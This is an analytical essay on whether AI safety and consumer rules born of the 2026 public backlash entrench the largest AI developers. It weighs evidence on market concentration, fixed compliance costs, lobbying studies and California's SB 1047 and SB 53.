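# Does regulation driven by public backlash entrench the largest AI developers?

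## Public backlash, AI rules and market concentration

Backlash against artificial intelligence means public hostility broad and strong enough to influence voters and lawmakers. In the United States, it grew through 2025 and 2026. People objected to data centres (warehouses of servers where AI companies train and run their models) near their homes, feared for their jobs, and worried that chatbots might harm children. Lawmakers have responded by introducing many bills and passing some laws.

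Much of the public anger is directed at the largest AI companies, but critics expect the resulting rules to protect those companies from competition, because a firm with billions in revenue can absorb a legal cost that would bankrupt a start-up. Others reply that very few firms can afford to train the most capable general-purpose models, so the industry would concentrate under almost any law. The firms that do train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called frontier developers. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computation they use in training.

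### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also flipped six governorships, bringing their total to 30. The six included Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where data-centre construction is heavy and the winners had campaigned on hard-line positions against the facilities, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

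Exit polls appear to show AI near the centre of the 2026 elections, but the figures from NBC and CBS are probably not independent. Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in the NBC News poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. (Other accounts of the same poll give the item as "AI and data centers".) CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reported that over half of voters called data centres a major factor, and that most thought AI does more harm than good. In 2025 a single research company, SSRS, polled voters for six news organisations, including NBC and CBS (CBS News, 2025). If that arrangement continued, both networks were reporting results from the same survey.

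Voters could call any number of issues a major factor, though. In results that CBS News (2026) published on election night, roughly nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, so 56% is modest by comparison. When pollsters made people choose a single issue, very few chose AI. Fewer than 1% of the electorate put AI and data centres first in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, and Gallup's respondents ranked them tenth of eleven issues. Both figures appear in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is wary of AI regulation. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, likewise found AI at the bottom of his list of what drove votes, at 1%.

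CBS News (2026) called the midterms clearly a referendum on President Trump. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that they looked more like a referendum on AI, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, but the issue rankings fit the CBS reading much better. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) offers some evidence for Yao's view. In it, researchers report that people who opposed data centres in an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after controlling for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But Democrats had campaigned on the issue, and some respondents may have taken their view of data centres from their party.

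People can rank an issue low and still largely agree on it. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, Buchanan's respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* reports that 68% of respondents to a national survey in June and July 2026 said that government does too little to regulate AI, while 8% said that it does too much. Among Republicans, 58% said that it does too little. The overall figure was 65% in February and March, but the difference could be sampling noise in groups of about 1,300.

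Politicians behaved as if the pressure were real. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promised in 2025 to make his state the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced a halt to new data-centre permits, but he still lost.

This combination of wide support and low priority plausibly affects who ends up writing the rules. Legislators have good reason to pass something about AI but little electoral reason to care about details such as how the law defines a covered company. Firms with lawyers care a great deal about those details. This is an inference, since none of the polls measured it, but it is one reason to separate the demand for regulation from the content of the regulation that follows.

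### What the rules cover

The rules and proposals fall into three kinds, which bear on different firms.

- **Safety duties on frontier developers.** These oblige the companies that train the most capable models to look for severe dangers and guard against them. A federal example is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026 and which would require independent audits and incident reports, among other things.
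- **Consumer and child-protection duties on AI products.** These attach to the thing a person actually uses, such as a companion chatbot or a hiring tool. They include age checks, limits on what a chatbot may discuss with a minor, and bans on discrimination by automated systems.
- **Limits on building or training.** Data-centre moratoria belong here. So does the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

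*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Both the agent's developer and the business operating it could be liable, so the bills would impose both safety and consumer duties.

The link between public anger and law is also closer for some of these rules than for others. It is closest for data centres, where voters imposed many of the limits themselves. Even there, hostility to AI itself was only one of several concerns. In the August survey, 28% of respondents raised environmental harm, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry. Frontier safety bills have more varied origins. Obernolte introduced his five months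 before the election, and Crowell & Moring trace the current interest in cybersecurity to recent breaches in which AI agents took part. The backlash seems to improve such bills' chances of passing, but there is less reason to think it produced them.

Many AI bills will fail. Democrats control Congress from January 2027, but the White House favours a light touch, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. The Cato Institute thinks the parties could agree on narrower issues, such as chatbots and young people's safety online, and expects the states to act if Congress stalls. State legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills over their last two sessions.

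### Two markets

"The AI industry" covers at least two markets, and a rule can concentrate one of them while leaving the other alone.

In the frontier-model market, developers compete to train the most capable models and sell access to them. Entry takes enormous computing power, and there are few competitors. Far more companies compete in the market for products built on models. They might pay per query to use a frontier model and turn it into a maths tutor, a legal research tool or a companion chatbot, or they might start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Frontier developers sell products too, so they compete in both markets, often against their own customers.

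A law requiring a yearly audit of every frontier model would not apply to the maths tutor's maker, which trains no such model. The law could discourage a fourth or fifth company from developing frontier models without changing the number of tutoring apps. A law requiring every chatbot to verify its users' ages would cost little per user for a frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users, but may ruin a three-person company. The product market could then become more concentrated with no change in who trains frontier models.

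Effects in one market can also spread to the other. If an audit duty made developers stop releasing open-weight models, product makers who relied on them would have to rent one from a frontier developer. Limits on data centres affect the price and supply of computing, which both markets need, and the Cato Institute worries that any shortage would fall on small and mid-size businesses. Any claim that regulation "entrenches big AI" therefore needs to specify the market.

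### Measuring concentration

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add a total of 400.

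Take a market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Now let a new rule drive out the smallest firm, and let its customers spread over the other three in proportion to their size. Each survivor's share grows by a factor of 100/90, giving about 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2%:

44.4² + 33.3² + 22.2² ≈ 1,975 + 1,111 + 494 ≈ 3,580

The loss of a firm with a tenth of the market raised the index by about 580 points. If all its customers had gone to the leader, the shares would be 50, 30 and 20%, and the index would be 3,800. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is "highly concentrated" above 1,800, and this market exceeds that level both before and after the firm's exit.

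The index's reliability depends on the market shares used to calculate it. It can give quite different results for the same AI companies depending on whether those shares measure revenue, users or computing power, and whether they cover the frontier market or the product market.

### Entrenchment

A high HHI shows that a few firms are large, but not that they are secure. Entrenchment is a lasting fall in the chance that a new or smaller firm displaces a leading one. Leading firms can be easy to displace in a concentrated market and hard to displace in a less concentrated one.

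A market can be less concentrated than another, as measured by the HHI, and still be much more entrenched. In one hypothetical market, one firm holds 70% and three others hold 10% each, for an HHI of 5,200. Technology moves fast there, so the leader has a one-in-four chance of losing its place each year, or about 94% over ten years. In a second market, four firms hold 25% each, for an HHI of 2,500, but they are protected by a licence that nobody else can get. The chance that an outsider displaces any of them is one in fifty each year, or about 18% over ten years.

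The definition also requires the effect to be lasting. A rule that delays small firms by six months while they hire a compliance officer has hurt them, perhaps badly, but it has not entrenched anyone if they then compete as before. Direct evidence of entrenchment is scarce in an industry this young because it depends on whether leading firms are displaced in the future. Most of the available evidence is indirect and measures concentration, entry and exit.

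### Concentration compared with what?

Even a well-measured rise in concentration after a law takes effect is by itself weak evidence that the law caused it. Estimating the law's effect requires comparing concentration under the law with what it would have been over the same period without it.

In the four-firm example, the index might climb from 3,000 to 3,580 in the years after a safety law passes. If the smallest firm would have quit anyway because it could no longer afford the chips for its next model, the index would have reached 3,580 without the law, and the law had no effect. But without the law, the small firm might have survived and a newcomer might have taken 10% of the market, drawn evenly from every firm's customers. The index would then have fallen to 2,530, so the law's effect is 1,050 points, nearly twice the visible rise. Part of that effect comes from the newcomer never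 having entered the market, which nobody would notice. Concentration could even fall after a law passes, but by less than it would have fallen without the law.

When the public is angry about AI, the alternative to a given bill is often another bill. If Congress rejects audits for frontier developers, the public will still be angry, and the next proposal might be a patchwork of state laws or a halt to new data centres. A rule might therefore concentrate the market more than no regulation would, but less than whatever would have passed instead. People who disagree about AI rules are often comparing them with different alternatives.

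### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry. It can happen in two opposite ways.

A leading firm may seek a demanding rule, such as a licence that takes a year and a large legal department to obtain, because the rule hurts its rivals more. Or the industry may weaken a rule that binds it by lobbying for exemptions, hiring the regulator's staff, or supplying the technical advice that an understaffed agency depends on. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, was referring to this weakening when he said, in remarks that Mills reported, that the AI industry was inviting lawmakers to regulate it, but not too much.

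Capture that burdens rivals raises concentration. If the industry instead weakens a rule, concentration may stay the same and small firms may even save money, but the public gets less protection than it wanted. A single bill can do both, for example by imposing audits that small developers struggle to afford while cancelling stricter state laws that large developers dislike. A company's support for a bill doesn't prove capture, because the company may want to burden competitors, think the bill is right, or both.

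### The two disputes

People disagree about whether rules born of the backlash protect the largest developers from competition, or whether the cost of computing would concentrate the industry with or without them. They also disagree about whether concentration is a danger or a help. Some argue that a handful of frontier developers is easier to oversee, since inspectors have fewer companies to watch and an agreement to slow down needs fewer signatures. Their opponents argue that a handful of very rich companies can more easily capture its regulators and gather economic and political power. Settling the first dispute would not settle what the law should be, because someone could accept that safety rules entrench the leaders and still favour the rules if a small industry is safer.

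## The case that safety rules protect the largest developers

The people who make this case mostly build, fund or speak for small companies. In autumn 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was chiefly to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was harming start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had backed a Californian transparency law. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit everyone.

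Sacks claimed both that the rules hurt small firms more than large ones and that large firms support them for that reason. The first claim could be true without the second, because a rule can bankrupt small competitors whatever its corporate supporters intended. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says much the same in *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*. It cites OpenAI's call for AI licensing in 2023 and describes such lobbying as ordinary business strategy.

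The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz popularised the name "Little Tech" for the companies that stand to lose from safety rules. The Little Tech argument is that start-ups keep the giants in check but have little say when officials write the rules. At a round table that Axios held in New York in June 2026, Dmitri Mirakyan, co-founder of the start-up Creed, said he saw a lot of "trying to use regulation to create a wider barrier of entry". A lobby group for start-ups sponsored the event, and the founders gave no figures to support their complaints, so the case rests mainly on the economics behind them.

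### Fixed compliance costs

A compliance cost, the cost of obeying a rule, is fixed if it does not grow with the firm's sales. For example, an auditor reviewing a company's safety procedures has much the same work to do whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Suppose a rule costs every firm $5 million a year, and every firm would otherwise keep 20% of its revenue as profit.

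| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit before the rule | Profit after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | $2 million | −$3 million |
| $25 million | 20% | $5 million | $0 |
| $100 million | 5% | $20 million | $15 million |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | $2 billion | $1.995 billion |

The smallest firm that can bear the cost is the one whose profit just covers it:

minimum revenue = yearly cost ÷ profit margin = $5 million ÷ 0.20 = $25 million

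At a 10% margin, the minimum would be $50 million. A rule that cost each firm 5% of its revenue would have no such minimum, because a firm of any size with a 20% margin would keep three-quarters of its profit.

Many start-ups lose money on purpose and live on their investors' cash, so for them $25 million is only a rough guide. A company with $50 million in cash that loses $20 million a year can last two and a half years. The $5 million-a-year duty would cut that to two. Investors might put up more if they expected the company to grow quickly, or they might invest elsewhere.

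The example also fits the market for AI products better than the market for frontier models. For a company that can afford to train a frontier model, $5 million is a small expense, so a rule would have to cost far more than that to keep such a company out.

R Street cites American banking as an example. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened financial rules, the number of community banks fell from 6,802 to 4,750 between 2012 and 2019. The economist Sam Peltzman also links the law to the exit of smaller banks, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). But small American banks had been disappearing for decades before the law, so the count alone doesn't show how much of the decline the law caused.

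Haste could make the fixed-cost problem worse. Deciding which firms to exempt takes time and information, so a legislature in a hurry may write one rule for all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from studies of European privacy law that uniform duties burden small firms more, and it recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

### Raising rivals' costs

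A leading firm can also gain from a rule that doesn't bankrupt any of its rivals. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman pointed out that antitrust law had concentrated on predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts prices to reduce its rivals' revenues. A firm can instead raise its rivals' costs. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987), they argued that this is a more credible threat than predatory pricing and can work even if the rivals stay in business. With Warren Schwartz, they also applied the idea to lobbying in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (1984).

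A testing rule might add $3 a month to a small firm's cost per chatbot subscriber but only 50 cents to the leader's. If the small firms raise their prices by $3, the leader can raise its own by $2, improve its price relative to theirs, and earn $1.50 more per subscriber each month. The rule would then raise both the leader's costs and its profits, so a company's willingness to pay for a rule does not show that the rule is against its interests.

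A rule can create this difference in costs by requiring what the leading company already does. R Street describes large cryptocurrency exchanges that built compliance systems and then lobbied for licences requiring such systems. Fear might produce the same result in AI even if no developer plans it. Frightened legislators who want a standard quickly will find that the leading developers have already written safety policies and that few other people have the expertise to propose an alternative. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that dependence on industry for expertise is one way the largest technology companies come to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

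### Delay and official discretion

If a company needs approval before it can launch, it also faces a delay. A start-up that spends $1 million a month and has $12 million left will use up half its money during a six-month review, before it has sold anything. An established developer has income from its existing products while it waits, and it gains whenever a rival's better product arrives late. In a market where models go out of date within months, the delay could matter more than the audit fee.

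Fear makes this kind of rule more likely. The public can blame officials for a disaster they permitted but won't miss a useful product that never appeared. Start-ups worry about delayed access to models as well as delayed launches. At the Axios event, Mehdi Jamei, who runs the start-up Veris AI, said that companies like his should get new frontier models before the public does. The participants feared that regulators would give large companies access first.

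Many rules leave officials to decide what they mean. When a statute demands "reasonable" precautions, an agency official has to judge whether a company has taken them. *The Interdependence of Hierarchical Institutions* (2019) summarises research in which firms with strong political connections faced lower hurdles from agencies than other firms. It also describes a revolving door, through which people who wrote complicated rules leave government and charge companies to explain them. A large developer can hire several such people, while a start-up may struggle to afford one.

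A hurried legislature is more likely to leave hard questions to an agency, which gives officials more discretion. Dickinson adds that revising rules is slow and legally risky for agencies. If he is right, a bad first version could last for years, disadvantaging small firms long enough to entrench the largest developers.

### Why industries seek regulation

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of why rules might favour the industry they cover. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit, though he allowed for exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey. He also argued that an industry with enough political power will use regulation to keep out new competitors. Readers now treat the article as almost synonymous with "regulatory capture", though it never uses the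 phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

His argument depends on who can organise. A small group of producers can pay for lobbying and campaigns more easily than a large, scattered group of consumers can (ProMarket, 2021). If a rule is worth $100 million to each of five companies and costs each of 100 million people $10, the companies will hire lawyers, but hardly anyone else will spend an evening reading the bill to save $10.

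Stigler's theory that industry controls regulation seems wrong about where the rules in the AI backlash come from. The voters who restricted data centres in 2026 were not acting on OpenAI's behalf. According to a critique in ProMarket, Stigler overclaimed by presenting industry control as the general rule. In Peltzman's milder version of the theory, a regulation can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition.

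Dickinson starts with the public instead, arguing that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation that entrenches incumbents. In this account, fear creates the demand for a law and organised companies influence its content. That fits the 2026 polls fairly well. Economists call this kind of alliance a bootlegger-and-Baptist coalition, after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profited from them.

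But many of Dickinson's historical examples are panics that look excessive in hindsight, such as those over comic books and video games. They show that frightened legislators can overreact, but not how often they do, and they are a poor guide to cases in which the danger was real.

### Do small firms bear the heaviest costs?

If compliance costs are largely fixed, small firms should devote a larger share of their resources to them. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured that share for American businesses from 2002 to 2014 and found a more complicated pattern.

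They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation. They then combined the ratings with a federal survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to compliance. The average share was 1.34% on their strictest definition, or 3.33% on a broad one that includes tax work.

The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees, then falls. For firms near that size, the share is about 47% greater than for the smallest firms and 18% greater than for the largest. A check of 14 million job advertisements found that mid-sized employers asked for more compliance skills than small or large ones did, even for the same occupation.

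The decline above 500 employees fits the fixed-cost argument. Large firms can afford full-time compliance specialists, whose share of compliance spending is almost three times as high at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50. Below 500 employees, exemptions appear to outweigh fixed costs. Trebbi and colleagues separated compliance tasks that respond to new legal requirements from those that respond to tougher enforcement. Legal requirements accounted for 97% of the gap between the smallest and mid-sized firms, so lighter inspection of small firms explains almost none of it.

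Small firms therefore do not inevitably suffer most from regulation, because lawmakers can spare them and in the United States often have. The concern is greater for a developer with 500 employees, which may be too big for an exemption but too small to spread the cost of specialists. Such a developer is also a more plausible challenger to the leading developers than a three-person company.

Even for that developer, the measured penalty is small. Firms near the peak spend about 1.67% of their wage bill on compliance, so an 18% gap is roughly a quarter of 1% of wages, which would rarely decide who wins a market.

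The true disadvantage could be larger, because the estimates omit some of the costs most relevant to entrenchment. They do not separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, and they exclude investments that firms abandon because of regulatory risk. They also leave out spending on outside lawyers and advisers, on whom a start-up probably relies more than the average firm. Data on existing firms also cannot capture start-ups that never formed because regulation discouraged them. Finally, the estimates are averages across all American regulation, so a badly designed AI law could create a much larger disadvantage.

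### Do large firms lobby for stricter rules?

Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, built a model of when a profit-seeking firm would want tougher regulation. Raising fixed costs reduces every firm's profit directly, but it also drives out the least productive firms, whose customers go to the survivors. The largest firms gain more from those customers than they lose in costs, so they lobby for the rule. If a rule instead raises the cost of each unit by the same proportion for everyone, no firm gains on its rivals and none lobbies in favour. (The chatbot example above works differently because the rule raises unit costs unevenly.)

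To test the model, they started with almost 2.3 million American lobbying reports from 1999 to 2020 and kept 127,850 that dealt with relevant kinds of regulation and came from firms with available financial data. They labeled 3,086 by hand as supporting stricter rules, opposing them, or taking no clear position. They then trained two classifiers on these labels, and the better one was 86% accurate. Larger firms were more likely to support stricter rules, especially in concentrated industries.

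The effect in this draft was tiny, however. A doubling of sales was associated with a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of support. The classifiers may also have missed a good deal of opposition, since they labeled about 97% of the reports with a clear position supportive, compared with a little under 80% in the hand-sorted sample.

Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) revised the study, using large language models to help classify more than 20,000 reports. In an article on the results, they report a much bigger effect: holding capital constant, a firm at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than one at the 25th. Both versions find an effect in the same direction, which is some reason to trust the direction, but the size of the effect is much less certain because the two estimates are so far apart.

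They also considered whether large firms might support regulation to shape the rule, advertise their quality, or improve their reputation. The link between size and support remained after they accounted for each reason. But lobbying reports do not record whether executives believe in a rule, so their support may be sincere. The 2024 draft also covered subjects such as intellectual property and trade remedies, where a large firm may want stricter rules for reasons unrelated to its rivals' compliance costs.

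They found that business closures were more common where regulation had intensified, and that small firms accounted for the entire increase. They caution that this does not prove regulation caused the closures.

The theory's prediction for frontier developers is unclear. In the 2024 draft, the link between firm size and support for regulation came mainly from the information and trade sectors, and the later article suggests that technology firms whose main asset is intellectual property can adapt to new rules and profit from the disruption. But firms with heavy debts and large physical investments tended to oppose stricter regulation. A developer that has borrowed billions to build its own data centres may have more to lose from a new rule than one that rents its computing power.

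## The case that rules aimed at the largest developers do not shut out small ones

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the California bill SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and undergo a yearly audit. When critics said the bill would crush small companies, Wiener replied that he did not want to cover them and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later the legislature passed Wiener's milder SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

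Wiener's allies include Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored both bills, and some scholars who think industry influence mostly weakens rules. They can accept that fixed costs hurt small firms, because they argue that small firms need not pay them. Trebbi and colleagues give them some support, finding that exemptions seem to outweigh fixed costs for American firms with fewer than 500 employees.

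### A tax on the leaders

A duty that binds only the leading developers works like a tax on them. If lawmakers exempted the small firms in the earlier chatbot example, the leader would still pay 50 cents a month per subscriber, but its rivals would pay nothing. The leader could raise its price and lose some customers to rivals, or keep its price and earn less.

Delaying leading developers' releases could help the developers behind them more than charging the leaders a fee would. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative commentary hostile to Anthropic, puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If a law required two extra months of testing before each leading model's release and exempted rivals, that gap would shrink to about two months.

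Whether a rule favours large developers also depends on the kind of duty it imposes. Townhall argues that liability, unlike the fixed cost of an audit, grows with what a product does. From the opposite side of the debate, Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* accepts that licensing might favour established firms, but doubts that any firm wants more liability. Under SB 1047, which relied partly on liability, a developer that broke the bill's rules could have been liable if its model then caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

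Nathan Calvin, who helped draft SB 1047 and later joined Encode, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that compliance would probably add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training a model. At 5%, a developer spending $100 million on training would pay another $5 million, which it could probably raise. Calvin's estimate is rough, since he based it on conversations with people who knew the work. If it is right, the cost is also too small to slow a leader much, so the estimate is stronger evidence that such duties do little harm to developers behind the leader than that they help them.

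One reply is that exemptions shrink over time. A threshold set at a fixed number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 Sacks objected that a draft federal bill from Anthropic set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A start-up that trained its first model with 10^24 FLOP and quadrupled its computation every year would reach that threshold in about 20 months.

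A spending floor protects small developers for longer. As Calvin pointed out, $100 million buys more computation each year, so developers can build better models while staying exempt. But lawmakers can lower the floor or let officials do it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, one version of SB 53 authorised the attorney general to adjust which companies the bill covered.

An exemption also ends just as a small firm becomes a serious challenger. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will stay just below the threshold to avoid the law's requirements. That would be an odd choice if compliance adds a few per cent to the cost of training, but a more plausible one if it causes long delays.

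Duties on large developers can also affect the exempt firms they supply, which is the harder problem for Wiener's side. Opponents of SB 1047 feared that companies like Meta would stop releasing open models to limit their liability, leaving nothing for start-ups that cannot afford to train their own, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Calvin conceded that people could hold this concern in good faith. Wiener promised that developers would not be held responsible for models that others had substantially retrained.

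Contracts for closed models could have a similar effect. A developer that must guard against misuse might require each customer to check users' identities, keep records and cover the developer's legal losses. A three-person company would have little power to refuse these terms, and a size threshold in the law would not limit them.

### Certification as an aid to entry

A customer often can't tell whether an unfamiliar developer's model is safe. A famous company can point to its record, but a new one has none, so a trustworthy certificate is worth more to the newcomer.

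Suppose a hospital is choosing between two equally useful systems. A leak of patient records would cost it $5 million, and it estimates the yearly chance of one at 1% with the established supplier and 10% with the newcomer. The expected yearly losses are $50,000 and $500,000, so the newcomer must charge $450,000 a year less to win the contract. If the hospital concludes from an inspection that the newcomer's risk is also 1%, the newcomer no longer needs the discount, and a $300,000 inspection would pay for itself with one customer.

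This argument is in tension with the previous one, because an exempt start-up avoids the cost of an audit but also goes without the certificate. To get one, it would need a way to volunteer for an audit. Customers might also come to expect certificates from every developer, which would leave a newcomer without one worse off than before.

A shortage of the verifiers who audit developers could do still more harm. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, compares the problem to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require independent audits, only the very largest developers would need verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, but start-ups seeking voluntary certificates could have to wait behind them. The bill's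 sponsors anticipated some of this, and the bill would require a federal watchdog to report each year on verifiers' capacity and barriers to entering their market.

Customers also have to trust the certifier. Sacks has accused METR, an evaluator that Anthropic's chief executive proposed for such work, of being entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff. If customers agreed with him, METR's approval would do little to help an unknown company. The certification argument remains a theory for frontier AI.

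### Clear duties and legal uncertainty

Developers face legal risk even without a new statute. Calvin argues that negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, and that software companies are wrong to think they are exempt. Someone harmed in an AI-assisted attack could sue, and a court would have to decide afterwards what the developer should have done.

Large companies can live with that uncertainty more easily. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $50 million lawsuit. The expected cost is $1 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue can afford. A start-up with $20 million in the bank would go bankrupt if it lost, and investors and customers know that. If a statute told the start-up which tests to run, and courts accepted those tests as reasonable care, running them could give it the protection that the large company gets from its size.

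(Bankruptcy cuts the other way as well. The start-up can lose only the $20 million it has, for an expected cost of $400,000, so legal risk may deter its founders less than the example suggests.)

A clear rule about who must comply also helps start-ups. Calvin compared the $100 million floor to a speed limit, which is somewhat arbitrary but easy to follow. If lawmakers had instead covered any model that seemed dangerous on balance, start-ups would have needed lawyers just to learn whether the law applied to them.

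Wiener's bills provided less clarity about what to do. SB 1047 required "reasonable care", and Calvin expected people to work out over time how much testing that meant. SB 53 is easier to obey because it mostly requires publication. But according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, it sets no minimum for the safety practices that companies publish. A company that follows SB 53 therefore can't point to an official standard of care if someone sues.

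Large developers may also get to define what counts as compliance. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. That would make compliance simpler for OpenAI, but would be less useful to a company without the staff to negotiate with a federal agency.

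### What the leaders' opposition shows

If safety rules protected the largest developers, those developers should welcome them. But OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came to favor it after amendments. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, says this proved the charge of regulatory capture "exactly wrong". In the fight over New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law, groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $15 million for and against the congressional campaign of its sponsor, Alex Bores, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

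*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for protective rules in recent decades, though they have often exploited existing ones. In Macedoni and Weinberger's lobbying data, however, larger firms are more likely to support stricter rules.

But a company's opposition to a rule shows only that it prefers no rule to that one, and a company can oppose a rule that would protect it. Suppose a rule would cost the leader $300 million a year and weaken its rivals enough to bring it $100 million in extra profit. The leader would lose $200 million overall and should fight the rule, even though the rule would make the leader harder to displace.

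Mark Zuckerberg's record fits this reading. In 2018 he said that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to follow additional rules, while a smaller one might struggle, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026). In 2024 his company opposed SB 1047.

Companies may also oppose a bill because they expect heavier rules to follow. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that AI companies opposed even the modest SB 53 for this reason, and Calvin read much of the hostility to SB 1047 the same way. This opposition is decent evidence against Sacks's claim about motives, at least for the companies that opposed these bills, but much weaker evidence on whether the rules would have entrenched them.

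### Capture that weakens rules

Some scholars think the usual story of regulatory capture has the direction wrong. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined how AI companies influence American policy and which outcomes might count as capture.

They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, and four with European or British policy organisations. They showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

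| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Claiming that regulation would cost America a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials seeking closeness to admired executives |
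| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Most of the experts feared that this influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts were doubtful. One thought that developers weren't yet seeking protection because their products had not succeeded commercially. The other thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant compared with the billion-dollar cost of a training run. Most experts did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy.

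These interviews help identify how companies exert influence, but they are weak evidence of how often each kind of capture occurs. The sample was small and not random. Wei and colleagues approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and their list of interviewees includes no start-up founders, who are most likely to complain about barriers to entry. The first sceptic's reason is also much weaker now that the leading developers earn billions.

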